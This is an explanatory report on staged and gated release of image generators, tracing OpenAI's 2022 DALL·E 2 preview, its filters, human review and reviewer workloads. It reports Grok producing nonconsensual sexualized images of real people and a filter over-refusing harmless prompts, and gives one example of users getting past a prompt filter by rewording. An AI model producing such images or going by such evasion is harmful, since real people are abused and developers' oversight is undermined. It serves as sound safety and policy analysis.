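# Staged access to generative image models: trusted-user previews, vetting and human review

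## What does it mean to release an image model in stages?

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a new picture from a written description, called a prompt, such as "a red bicycle against a church wall". The *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) from OpenAI, the American company that makes the DALL·E image models, gives a similar definition. A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. It often includes the work of a red team, people who look for a system's faults and misuses before release.

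In staged access, a developer opens a finished model to successively larger groups of users and runs checks between the stages. The early period, when only a limited group may use the model, is called the preview.

### Using a model versus having it

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which it learned in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

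A developer can share an image model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send prompts and receive images, either through a website or app or through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send the requests. Or it can post the weights for anyone to download. A model released this way has open weights.

The difference matters because many of the safeguards sit outside the model. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, separate the model from the system a developer builds around it, which can include an interface, usage logs and a content moderation filter. On the developer's servers, every prompt has to pass through that system. A classifier (a model that sorts prompts or images into allowed and forbidden) can stop a request, and staff can check suspect images afterwards, which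 is called human review. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home can leave all of this out. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, describe locally run models as hard or impossible to monitor. They also list good reasons to want one: privacy for sensitive data, freedom to adapt the model, and a version that nobody can change or switch off.

### What developers are worried about

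Sexual images of real people are probably the best-measured harm. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok, the chatbot that users of the social network X can summon into a public thread. They collected about two million public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined some 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of those, Grok had produced a sexualized image of a real person without consent. About 81% of the targets were feminine-presenting and nearly a quarter were private individuals. The 3% figure could be low, because roughly 1,400 further conversations had images that the researchers could no longer retrieve, possibly because X's moderators had removed some of them. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2.2% said that someone had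 generated intimate images of them without their consent.

Sexual images of children are the gravest case. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that searches for this material online, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14% on the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). This counts only what its analysts found, so it is a minimum. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) dates the big change to 2021–2022, when open-source diffusion models (the usual technology behind image generators) let people with no technical skill make such pictures. Labelling the output as synthetic does not help in this case, because the image is harmful even when everyone knows that a machine made it.

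Evidence on whether labels work better against deceptive pictures is not encouraging. In one study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most viewers still missed them. In its 2022 risk document for DALL·E 2, quoted in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI also raised the concern that convincing fakes could change how people judge the authenticity of all pictures, including real ones.

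Stereotyped depictions are a different sort of problem because they can occur without any misuse. For example, a user might ask for pictures of a chief executive and get a man every time. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that early users of DALL·E 2 had flagged biased images, which helped it build and test a fix. The company had removed sexual and violent pictures, about 5% of the total, from the training data, and The Decoder reported that this made the model's bias worse. OpenAI suggested that because women appear more often in sexual images, an over-cautious filter also removes more innocent pictures of women. A developer would probably have to look at a lot of real output to catch every interaction like this.

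### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out the usual way to classify release options. Irene Solaiman, who worked on release policy at OpenAI and later at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, arranged five years of AI releases into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Google's Imagen |
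| Gradual or staged | Use what the developer has opened so far | OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019 |
| Hosted | Type prompts into the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run the weights themselves, though some components stay private | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Run, study and rebuild everything, training data included | BigScience's BLOOM |

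Further down the table, outside researchers can examine more and the developer has less control. Solaiman sees drawbacks at both ends, because closed models concentrate power in a few rich companies and open ones make harmful use harder to stop.

Staged access doesn't quite fit this scheme. The other five levels describe what outsiders can do with a model at a given time, while staging describes how that changes. A developer can move a model in stages from closed to hosted, or from hosted to downloadable, and during each stage the model is also at one of the other levels. The comparable table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven levels of access and no row for staging, which seems cleaner. The report describes staging separately, as a strategy of releasing a model to progressively larger groups.

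Solaiman also distinguishes public access from gated access, in which the developer selects the users. This distinction applies across the levels. The previews discussed here are gated. They are also staged, because the group of users grows, and hosted, because the developer keeps the weights.

### Staging by size and staging by user

The standard example of a staged release is GPT-2, which generates text rather than images and was staged by model size rather than by who had access. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to release the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It instead released a much smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8% of the full size. OpenAI had no schedule of stages at that point and promised only to discuss its strategy again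 in six months. That same month, the digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model.

The stages came in May, when OpenAI defined "staged release" as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The family had four members, and their size is a count of their weights, or parameters. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, set out the sequence, OpenAI released 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the start. (OpenAI's first posts give slightly different counts for the same models.)

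OpenAI used the time between releases for research. Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public had them, some under a legal agreement and some through a secure interface that let them sample text without holding the model. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the medium model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four ideologies after some further training on extremist writing. OpenAI's staff also watched public forums, where they found talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was carrying it out.

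By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and larger language models were already public by the time of the last stage. OpenAI still completed all the stages, partly to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

GPT-2's staged release is a weaker test case than it looks. OpenAI found little misuse, but it would also have found little if the model had never been very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues conceded in the 2019 report that governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe than amateurs on a forum. The release is decent evidence that a developer can carry out such a plan and learn from it, but it is unknown whether staging it over nine months prevented any harm.

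Withholding larger models also holds back the uses that the developer wants to encourage, because a smaller model is worse at everything, not just at writing fake news. And the findings at each stage concern a different model from the one that the developer is about to release, so somebody has to extrapolate.

Staging by user group avoids both problems. The model stays the same while the developer gives more people access to it. OpenAI, for example, began its 2022 preview of DALL·E 2 with a limited number of trusted users (OpenAI, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). A trusted user is a person the developer has chosen or approved for early access. The developer may first do some vetting, which is any check on who a person is or what they intend. It may also set a volume cap, a limit on how many images users can generate, per person or in total.

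OpenAI had tried something like this on a small scale with its four GPT-2 partners, but had run into the problem that the more partners hold a copy of a model, the more likely it is that one of them leaks it or gets hacked. A hosted preview avoids this problem because adding users does not add copies of the weights.

### What a developer can take back

The main argument for releasing a model slowly is that a developer can always widen access later, but can narrow it again only if the weights have stayed on its own servers.

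If users of a hosted image model discover a phrase that slips past the filter, the developer can block it for everyone that afternoon. It can also suspend the accounts involved, lower the volume cap, turn off a feature such as editing photographs of faces, or close the whole service. The developer can do none of this to weights that people have already downloaded. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined people will find a copy that someone saved or reposted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after a weight release as irreversible and notes that the safeguards in released models are relatively easy to remove.

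The developer of a hosted model can withdraw access, but not the images already made. On X, as Fontana and colleagues point out, the request, the image and its publication all happen in one public thread, so a victim may be exposed before any moderator has looked. Withdrawing access therefore helps most when the model is producing few images and someone notices the bad ones quickly, which is a decent argument for starting with a small group. Being able to withdraw access also doesn't limit abuse unless the developer does so. Grok's weights stayed on its developer's servers throughout the study period, and about 3% of the image conversations still ended in abuse.

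In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, turned this reasoning into a general approach. Shevlane starts from the observation that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does a job. Developers had mostly argued about how much of the information to publish. Structured access means letting people use the tool while withholding the information they would need to rebuild or alter it.

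Shevlane argues that developers can't publish only the harmless part of the information about this kind of technology, because there is no such part. Users either know too little to run the model or know enough to do whatever they like with it. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot.

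Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are in the software, such as filters, and others are procedural, such as vetting or quotas. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the first set by changing the model or making their own, and the simplest is to keep the weights on a server. Shevlane says GPT-2 does not qualify, because OpenAI handed over smaller models with no control over what people did to them. A vetted preview of a hosted image model does qualify, at least in outline. Structured access is still separate from staged release, since a company can run it for years without adding a stage.

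One objection to staged release is that it puts a private company in charge of who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that open release doesn't share power in the way people assume, because it lets each user do as they like with the model but gives nobody a say over what the others do. The second point is a good one, but the first depends on institutions that a developer running its own preview can do without, leaving the company alone to decide who gets in. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board choose the early users, partly on the grounds that auditors are less likely to publish unflattering results if the developer can respond by cutting off their access.

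## How did OpenAI widen access to DALL·E 2 in 2022?

OpenAI made those decisions alone for DALL·E 2. It opened the model in April 2022 to about 400 people, most of them staff or acquaintances of the company, and by the end of September anyone could sign up. During those months it dropped two of the rules that the first users had accepted, a ban on commercial use and a request not to share realistic faces.

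### The red team and the first 400 users

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL·E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to release it only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. Wired reported that several red teamers would have preferred a model that produced no faces.

OpenAI might have limited the release even without the red team's recommendation, because it already had a habit of starting small. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* pointed out during the preview that GPT-3, the company's large text generator, had no public release until November 2021, and that the first DALL·E had never had one. OpenAI also described the preview as part of an existing strategy of beginning with a small group.

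The ban on commercial use was a bigger change from how OpenAI had released GPT-3. OpenAI had let vetted developers and companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still studying its biases, such as its tendency to associate Muslims with violence. When Vox asked about this in 2021, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team conceded that the order of commercial release and research might have to change for future models. OpenAI did change it for DALL·E 2, allowing the first users to make images only for non-commercial purposes and keeping the model out of its API.

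According to Analytics India Magazine, OpenAI's system card, *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, listed up to 400 initial users: 200 OpenAI employees, ten creatives, a few researchers and 165 "company friends". The "company friends" included board members, a few employees of Microsoft (which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019) and some friends and family of OpenAI's staff. If all 400 places were filled, about 25 went to researchers, so researchers and creatives together held roughly 35 places, or 9%.

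The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) later described the preview as opening to "200 artists, researchers, and trusted users", half of Vox's figure. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI left out its own employees, since 400 minus 200 employees is 200. If so, the later wording is a bit flattering, because it lists artists first when there were ten of them and 165 company friends.

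The version of that timeline on OpenAI's website also gives confusing dates. It puts the start of the preview in March 2022, the first weekly admissions from the waitlist in April and the beta (the larger trial that followed the preview) in June, but OpenAI's dated announcements put the last two on 18 May and 20 July. An archived copy of the same post by OpenAI (2022) gives April, May and July, which fits the announcements, so those are the months to use. Every entry on the website except the one for September is exactly a month early, even those for 2020 and 2021, probably because of a fault in how the site handles dates.

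### Why OpenAI kept the group small

According to the system card, OpenAI's most practical reason for keeping the preview small was that it expected few enough images for people to review them and study possible misuse. The company also wanted to learn as much as it could about where the risks lay before going further. It placed the preview in the tradition of structured access, which it said had already informed the release of GPT-3.

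OpenAI acknowledged that a hand-picked preview is not inclusive and may favour some groups over others, and that the restrictions gave the company power over what people did with their images. It still considered limited access "overall right", at least as a starting point, and said it would support longer-term research by giving researchers access to the underlying model through a separate programme.

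In a system card passage that Vox quotes, OpenAI also acknowledged that even if the preview did no direct harm, it could show other developers what the technology was capable of and lead them to invest more in it. Keeping the preview small did little to solve this problem, because people without access could still see the results, and 400 enthusiastic users with social media accounts were probably enough to alert competitors. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* describes DALL·E images taking over its writer's Twitter feed for weeks before he had access himself.

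Vox was not convinced that learning from users was a good enough reason to launch, even on this scale. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, had told the outlet that contact with real users is valuable because there is a lot a developer can't predict. Vox replied that many of the problems were already known. I think this is right about stereotypes. OpenAI's own system card included examples of what the model drew when asked for a lawyer or a flight attendant, so finding those problems didn't require a preview. The argument is less persuasive about misuse, which depends on what users think of trying.

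Brundage also said that some of OpenAI's researchers were keen to release the model because they could see others catching up.

### The rules for early users

In a statement quoted in Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the trusted users had to agree to the company's content policy and that people and software were monitoring the images.

The policy prohibited violent, pornographic and hateful pictures, and it was stricter about politics. By July, according to Michigan Public (2022), OpenAI did not allow images of ballot boxes or protests, or anything else that might influence the political process. This ruled out many harmless pictures, such as an illustration for a leaflet on how to vote, presumably because a filter can recognize a ballot box much more easily than an intention to mislead voters. The policy also banned depictions of real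 people. Joanne Jang, the product manager for DALL·E, said that the company was still refining the rules, so the policy users agreed to could change while they were using the model.

OpenAI could enforce part of this with software that refused prompts or uploaded pictures. It relied on users to follow two further rules, which asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces and to flag any problematic images they came across. Users who broke the content policy could lose their accounts after a human reviewer confirmed the violation.

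The rule on faces applied only to sharing, so users could still make images of faces. This makes sense if the concern is other people seeing the picture, since a portrait that nobody else sees can't fool or offend them. But OpenAI can't take back an image that a user has saved, so the rule depended on users choosing to follow it. In May the company said it believed the two requests had been effective in limiting harm and that it planned to continue them. It gave no figures for how many users had complied.

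### How realistic faces came to be allowed

The plan to continue lasted about five weeks. On 21 June 2022, OpenAI emailed its testers to tell them that they could now share realistic faces, as long as the people in the pictures did not exist. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* quotes the email. (In The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022), the change appears as permission to generate faces at all, but OpenAI's request in May had only been about sharing them.)

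The email attributed the decision to two new safety measures:

- The system now rejected attempts to create the likeness of any public figure, including celebrities. Until then it had blocked only political figures.
- It also stopped users from uploading a picture of a human face in order to generate similar ones.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had feared fraud with fake images of celebrities and politicians, and the two measures make sense as a response. A user has two obvious ways to get a picture of a particular person from an image model. Typing the name works for people who appear often enough in the training data for the model to have learned their faces, while supplying a photograph could work for anyone. The first measure was aimed at names and the second at photographs. If both worked perfectly, nearly all the remaining realistic faces would be of people who don't exist.

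A realistic picture of people who don't exist can still mislead. The Decoder gave the example of a photorealistic image of fictional children in a war zone, which could have a political effect without showing anyone famous. The outlet thought OpenAI's rules would probably prohibit such an image as deception. But neither of the new measures would have blocked it, so OpenAI would have had to rely on its other filters, its monitoring or the user's honesty.

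A bigger discrepancy is that OpenAI's reason for dropping the rule did not match its reason for imposing it. In May, OpenAI said it had asked users not to share faces while it worked to understand and address the biases that the model had learned from its training data. It did not mention fraud. Blocking celebrities does not address those biases, since a model can stereotype people who don't exist. OpenAI did not introduce its bias fix until July, so for some weeks users were free to share realistic faces from a model with a known bias problem that the company had not yet treated. OpenAI may well have worried about both fraud and bias from the start and mentioned only bias in May. Still, anyone relying on the May post would have expected OpenAI to introduce the bias fix before dropping the rule.

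One of the two measures, a ban on editing real human faces, did not last long either. Creative Bloq noted that OpenAI had just removed it when the service opened to everyone in September, and warned that people could now alter someone's picture without permission.

### From a thousand users a week to open sign-up

OpenAI had started admitting people from its waitlist a month before the change on faces. On 18 May it announced that it would add up to 1,000 a week. Computing power was short, which probably limited the pace along with safety concerns. Platformer reported that OpenAI had cut the number of images per prompt to six to admit more people.

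The next big step came nine weeks after that announcement. At 1,000 a week, OpenAI would have added about 9,000 users in that time, though the true number could be higher because the company said it hoped to speed up. The group also became more varied than the original 400, which included ten creatives. By July, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 extending creativity*, it included more than 3,000 artists from over 118 countries. One of the preview's artists had used the model to make a cover for Cosmopolitan magazine.

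On 20 July, OpenAI said in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waitlist over the following weeks. If the preview had really grown by about 1,000 users a week, this was roughly a hundredfold increase in pace. Not everyone accepts an invitation, but even a modest response would have brought in far more users than the preview had.

OpenAI also changed the terms, giving each user 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in every later month. One credit covered either a prompt, which returned four images, or an edit or variation, which returned three. Users could buy more credits at $15 for 115, or a little over three cents an image. Users also received full commercial rights to their images, including those made during the preview, when commercial use was not allowed. Artists who couldn't afford the price could apply for a subsidy.

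The July step turned a research project into a paid product and multiplied its users at the same time, which makes it harder to learn from. People who pay for a tool and sell what they make with it are likely to ask for different things than testers using it for free, and OpenAI had little experience with such customers on this model before it sent out a million invitations. A more cautious plan would have made the two changes separately, for example by first letting a few thousand existing users sell their images.

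OpenAI removed the waitlist on 28 September 2022, when DALL·E 2 had more than 1.5 million active users making over two million images a day. The service kept its "beta" label and its prices, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). OpenAI was also beginning a second, smaller staged release for companies that wanted to build the model into their own products. It was testing an API with several customers and planned to offer it more widely soon.

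### What OpenAI said would justify each step

OpenAI gave reasons each time it relaxed a restriction.

| Step in 2022 | Reasons that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 new users a week (May) | Improved text filters, better automated detection of violations, and a low rate of flagged images |
| Permission to share realistic faces (June) | Blocks on the likenesses of public figures and on uploaded faces |
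| Invitations to a million people (July) | The same two blocks, more accurate content filters, a technique for more diverse images of people, and continued monitoring |
| Open sign-up (September) | Stronger filters against sexual, violent and other banned content, and new ways to detect and respond to misuse |

These lists of improvements don't include a threshold, meaning a level of safety that the system had to reach before OpenAI would let more people in. In May, the company hoped to admit users faster as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system. In July, it wrote that its improvements had "helped us gain confidence" to invite more people. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* also uses the word "confidence" in its summary of the whole process, under the heading "Phased deployment based on learning". OpenAI did not say in these posts how it measured confidence, how much was enough, or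 what result would have made it stop.

In OpenAI's defence, any number it picked before the preview would have been partly arbitrary, and the preview was supposed to show what was worth measuring. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Vox in 2022 that the field had no standard way to measure bias in these models. The AI company Anthropic had made a similar complaint about deployment in general, saying that without common standards each developer has to work out its own policy.

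This defence is stronger for April than for July. By May, OpenAI was publishing the share of images that its system flagged and the share of those flags that reviewers upheld. It could have promised to pause invitations if either figure rose above a set level, and to publish both figures again before removing the waitlist. Such a threshold would have been crude and easy to criticize, but outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI kept to it.

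The lack of one matters because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hurry. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* noted that Midjourney, a rival image generator, had opened its beta in mid-July and that Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, had come out in August. One of OpenAI's two largest expansions came within days of Midjourney's beta, and the other about a month after Stable Diffusion's release. This timing is consistent with OpenAI having become confident in its filters, but also with it worrying about losing users.

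## How does limiting the number of images make human review possible?

In under two working days, one person could have checked every image that OpenAI flagged during the first six weeks of the DALL·E 2 preview. By November 2026, people were making so many images with OpenAI's models that checking the same share of them would have taken about 420 full-time reviewers, and glancing at every image would have taken about 139,000. The preview's small size made human review practical, as OpenAI had hoped, but it is less clear how much a reviewer can tell from looking at an image.

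### From a prompt to a suspended account

On a hosted model like DALL·E 2, moderation can have up to five steps:

1. A filter checks the prompt and any picture the user has uploaded, and refuses those that seem to break the rules.
2. The model generates the image.
3. Software or a user flags the image as a possible violation.
4. A reviewer looks at the flagged image and decides whether it breaks the rules.
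5. The developer warns the user, or suspends or closes the account.

A prompt filter checks only words, so a user can sometimes get past it by rewording the prompt. For example, OpenAI banned images of blood, but Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022), an NPR report, found that users could get much the same picture by asking for "red liquid". Checking the picture is more likely to catch this.

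OpenAI's filter also refused many harmless prompts. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations*, AlexTully reported getting a warning for an anime drawing of a man's first day in Japan. Another user got no warning for a monkey on a skateboard or a Taj Mahal made of cheese, but did get one for a monkey on a skateboard made of cheese.

A developer can check an image before or after the user receives it. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, but the user has to wait. DALL·E 2 returned images within seconds, so having a person check each one first would have made the product much slower. Software is fast enough to do this, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card, a monitor now checks each finished image before the user sees it.

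People who review images after the user has received them have more time than those who review them beforehand. They can close the user's account and use the case to improve the filters, but they can't keep the user from getting the image.

OpenAI seems to have done most of its human review after users had received their images, since its published figures cover images they had already downloaded or shared. It could probably have held each flagged image until somebody had looked at it, because there were at most about 36 a day during the first six weeks, and few users would have noticed.

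OpenAI also described the last two steps in different orders. In May 2022 it said that reviewers confirmed violations, which led to deactivated accounts. OpenAI's undated help article *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?* says that accounts were suspended automatically, and that staff then checked whether each suspension was justified and restored access if it wasn't. OpenAI may have used one route for flagged images and another for repeatedly refused prompts. Or it may have switched the order as it grew, since the article begins by saying that the company was "ramping up" access. Suspending first is easier for a busy developer. If the reviewers fall behind, a wrongly suspended user waits for access, whereas under the May arrangement a real offender would have kept generating images.

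### What the May 2022 figures measure

OpenAI reported on 18 May 2022 that users had created over 3 million images. The company had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or publicly shared, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations.

The figures don't support the conclusion in The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* that 450 of the three million images broke OpenAI's rules. The article took 0.05% of 3 million, which is 1,500, and then 30% of that, which is 450. This calculation has two problems, one that could make the result too high and one that could make it too low.

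The 0.05% applies only to images that users downloaded or shared, and OpenAI didn't say how many there were. Most people who use an image generator throw away most of what it makes. If users downloaded or shared one image in five, the rate applies to 600,000 images, which gives at most 300 flags and about 90 confirmed violations. The number of confirmed violations was therefore probably much lower than 450.

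This figure could be much lower than the total number of violations because it excludes forbidden images that nobody flagged or that users viewed on screen but never downloaded.

Two standard measures separate these questions. Precision is the share of flagged images that break the rules, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking images that get flagged. OpenAI's 30% is a precision figure. It did not publish recall, which matters more for safety. Suppose again that reviewers confirmed 90 violations. OpenAI's May post would have been the same whether the system had caught 90% of all violations, missing 10 out of 100, or only 10%, missing 810 out of 900.

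Recall is harder to measure because someone has to look for violations among images that the software passed. The usual way is to review a random sample. At five seconds an image, one person can glance at 50,000 unflagged images in about 70 hours. If none of them broke the rules, the true violation rate would be below 0.006% with 95% confidence, by a common rule of thumb (divide three by the sample size). Among 600,000 images, that would mean fewer than 36 missed violations and a recall of at least about 70%. OpenAI could have done this with less than two weeks of one reviewer's time, and it may have done so without publishing the result.

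OpenAI knew that its classifier could miss bad images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, its account of how it cleaned the training data, describes one labelling technique that reduced false alarms but did not find any more of the bad images the classifier was missing. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, noted which known bad images they tended to miss, and had people label similar-looking images. This classifier filtered training data rather than users' output, but the same approach could have worked for both.

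OpenAI's later system card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), comes closer to reporting recall by giving how many violating images the company's image check caught. But the test used prompts written to provoke violations, and an AI grader decided which images counted as violating, so the result isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

### How many reviewers it would take

The staffing estimates here assume that a reviewer works 40 hours a week and needs five seconds to glance at an image and 30 seconds to judge a flagged one. They also assume that software flags 0.05% of all images, based on a May figure from OpenAI that covered only downloaded and shared images.

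Image volumes have grown greatly since OpenAI reported 2 million a day in September 2022. After ChatGPT launched an upgraded image generator in spring 2025, users made more than 700 million images in little over a week, according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT users have generated over 700M images since last week, OpenAI says*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) reported more than 3 billion images a week, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reported 4 billion a week.

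| Period | Images | Reviewers needed to glance at all of them | Reviewers needed for a flagged 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six weeks of the preview, 2022 | 3 million in total | 17 | Under one (12.5 hours of work in total) |
| September 2022 | 2 million a day | 490 | One or two |
| September 2026 | 3 billion a week | 104,000 | 310 |
| November 2026 | 4 billion a week | 139,000 | 420 |

Reviewing the preview's 3 million images at five seconds each would take about 4,200 hours. One person works 240 hours in six weeks, so reviewing them in that time would take about 17 people. In September 2022, the daily load was about 2,800 hours of review. That would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week, or a staff of 490 if each person had two days off a week.

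For comparison, *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)*, a paper about hiring content moderators, gives a range of 1,500 to 10,000 moderators for an established platform. OpenAI could therefore hire enough people today to judge the flagged images if 0.05% of its images were flagged, but glancing at every image would take about 14 times the largest workforce in that range.

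Five seconds per image is probably optimistic. At that rate, a reviewer would check 5,760 images in an eight-hour day, whereas Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, cite an estimate of 700 to 2,000 items a day for social media moderators. At 2,000 a day, the preview would have needed 50 people rather than 17. Its reviewers could have worked faster than moderators, though, because moderators get the difficult cases and DALL·E 2 returned several pictures for each prompt, which a reviewer could scan together. Thirty seconds looks safer, since Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, say that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for a decision.

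The 0.05% figure is the weakest assumption, because it comes from a few hundred people who mostly worked for OpenAI or knew someone there. The general public might behave much worse. Fontana and colleagues found a rate of abuse of roughly 3% on Grok. If OpenAI had to review that share of 4 billion images a week, it would need about 25,000 reviewers.

### Which limit kept the numbers down

A developer can limit how many images each person generates or how many people it admits. OpenAI did both in the preview. Michigan Public reports that each person could generate up to 50 images a day and that this limit was meant to reduce strain on OpenAI's servers. The Decoder, however, listed image limits alongside human review among the company's safety measures. Both could be true, since a cap affects reviewers the same way whatever its purpose.

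A limit of 50 images a day is inconsistent with OpenAI's total of 3 million. If 400 people had each made 50 images a day for six weeks, they would have made only 840,000. The most likely explanation is that the limit was 50 prompts, each of which returned several images. The same report describes the later credits as one image each, although a credit used on a prompt produced four.

The number of users mattered far more than the cap. With roughly 400 users, the preview's 3 million images in six weeks come to about 180 per person per day. In September, 1.5 million users made 2 million images a day, or little more than one each. The average user made less than a hundredth as many images as in the preview, but the daily total was about 28 times higher. A cap per person can stop one determined user from flooding the system, but it can't keep the total small enough to review when the developer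 invites a million people. By then OpenAI was also selling extra credits, so the cap mostly limited how many images people could make without paying.

Because the total was small, OpenAI could also have lowered the threshold for how suspicious an image must look before a person sees it, though it doesn't seem to have done this much. A lower threshold catches more violations but also sends reviewers more innocent images. If OpenAI had flagged 5% of the preview's images instead of 0.05%, five reviewers could have checked them all in the six weeks. Most of the extra flags would have been wrong, but the rest would have been violations that the software was missing, which are the most useful for improving it. At the November 2026 volume, flagging 5% would take about 42,000 reviewers.

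### Why looking at everything works less well than it sounds

Seventeen reviewers glancing at all 3 million images would still have missed some violations, and probably a larger share than people who look only at flagged images. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport baggage screeners, and calls it "particularly stubborn".

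Violations may have made up much less than 1% of images in the preview, but they made up about 30% of flagged images, which is closer to the conditions in which people miss few. Flagging therefore saves time and also helps reviewers stay alert, because they see bad images often enough. Violations are rarer among unflagged images, so people who check a random sample of these to estimate the software's recall will tend to overlook some of what it missed and overestimate its recall.

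The problem may be smaller for the most blatant images than these search experiments suggest, because a photorealistic beheading is harder to overlook than a knife in a cluttered suitcase. The effect probably matters more for violations that depend on a detail, such as whether a person in a sexual picture looks under 18.

Having several people judge each image can reduce errors, but it may not help when individuals miss most violations. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a set of labelling experiments, found that groups mostly made fewer errors than individuals. The exceptions included one condition in which 10% of the items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. Simple majority voting shows why. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of violations, the majority misses only about 22%, but if each misses 55%, the majority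 misses about 57%, because voting favours the answer each reviewer is more likely to give.

### What a picture doesn't show

Even an attentive reviewer sees only the image and whatever the developer supplies with it, and some rules depend on facts that aren't in either. A realistic picture of a flooded town could be for a novel's cover or for a false news report. A picture of a woman in a bikini could show the user, a friend who agreed to it, or a colleague who doesn't know it exists. The reviewer also can't know how the picture will be used later.

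Courts also have trouble judging intent. In KQED's *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, a 2022 interview, the digital forensics expert Hany Farid discussed California's laws on deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people), which require proof that the maker intended harm. He called intent "very, very difficult" to prove. A moderator has 30 seconds to judge it and, unlike a court, cannot question the person.

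Studies that ask several people to label the same images suggest that the difficulty is greatest where intent matters. They usually report a statistic called kappa, because raw agreement can mislead. If almost every image is harmless, two reviewers who approve everything will agree almost all the time without having noticed anything. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

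κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two trained annotators agreed on 89.6% of the labels in one image task, but kappa was only 0.72. Together, these figures imply that the annotators would have agreed on about 63% of the labels by chance.

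The most relevant comparison is *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), whose annotators all had a background in AI safety. They agreed with an average kappa of 0.85 on one group of tasks but 0.63 on malicious image edits. According to the paper, agreement on the edits was lower because harmful intent can be hard to infer from the edited picture, especially when the change is small. By contrast, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement on images made from deliberately harmful prompts, such as requests for gore.

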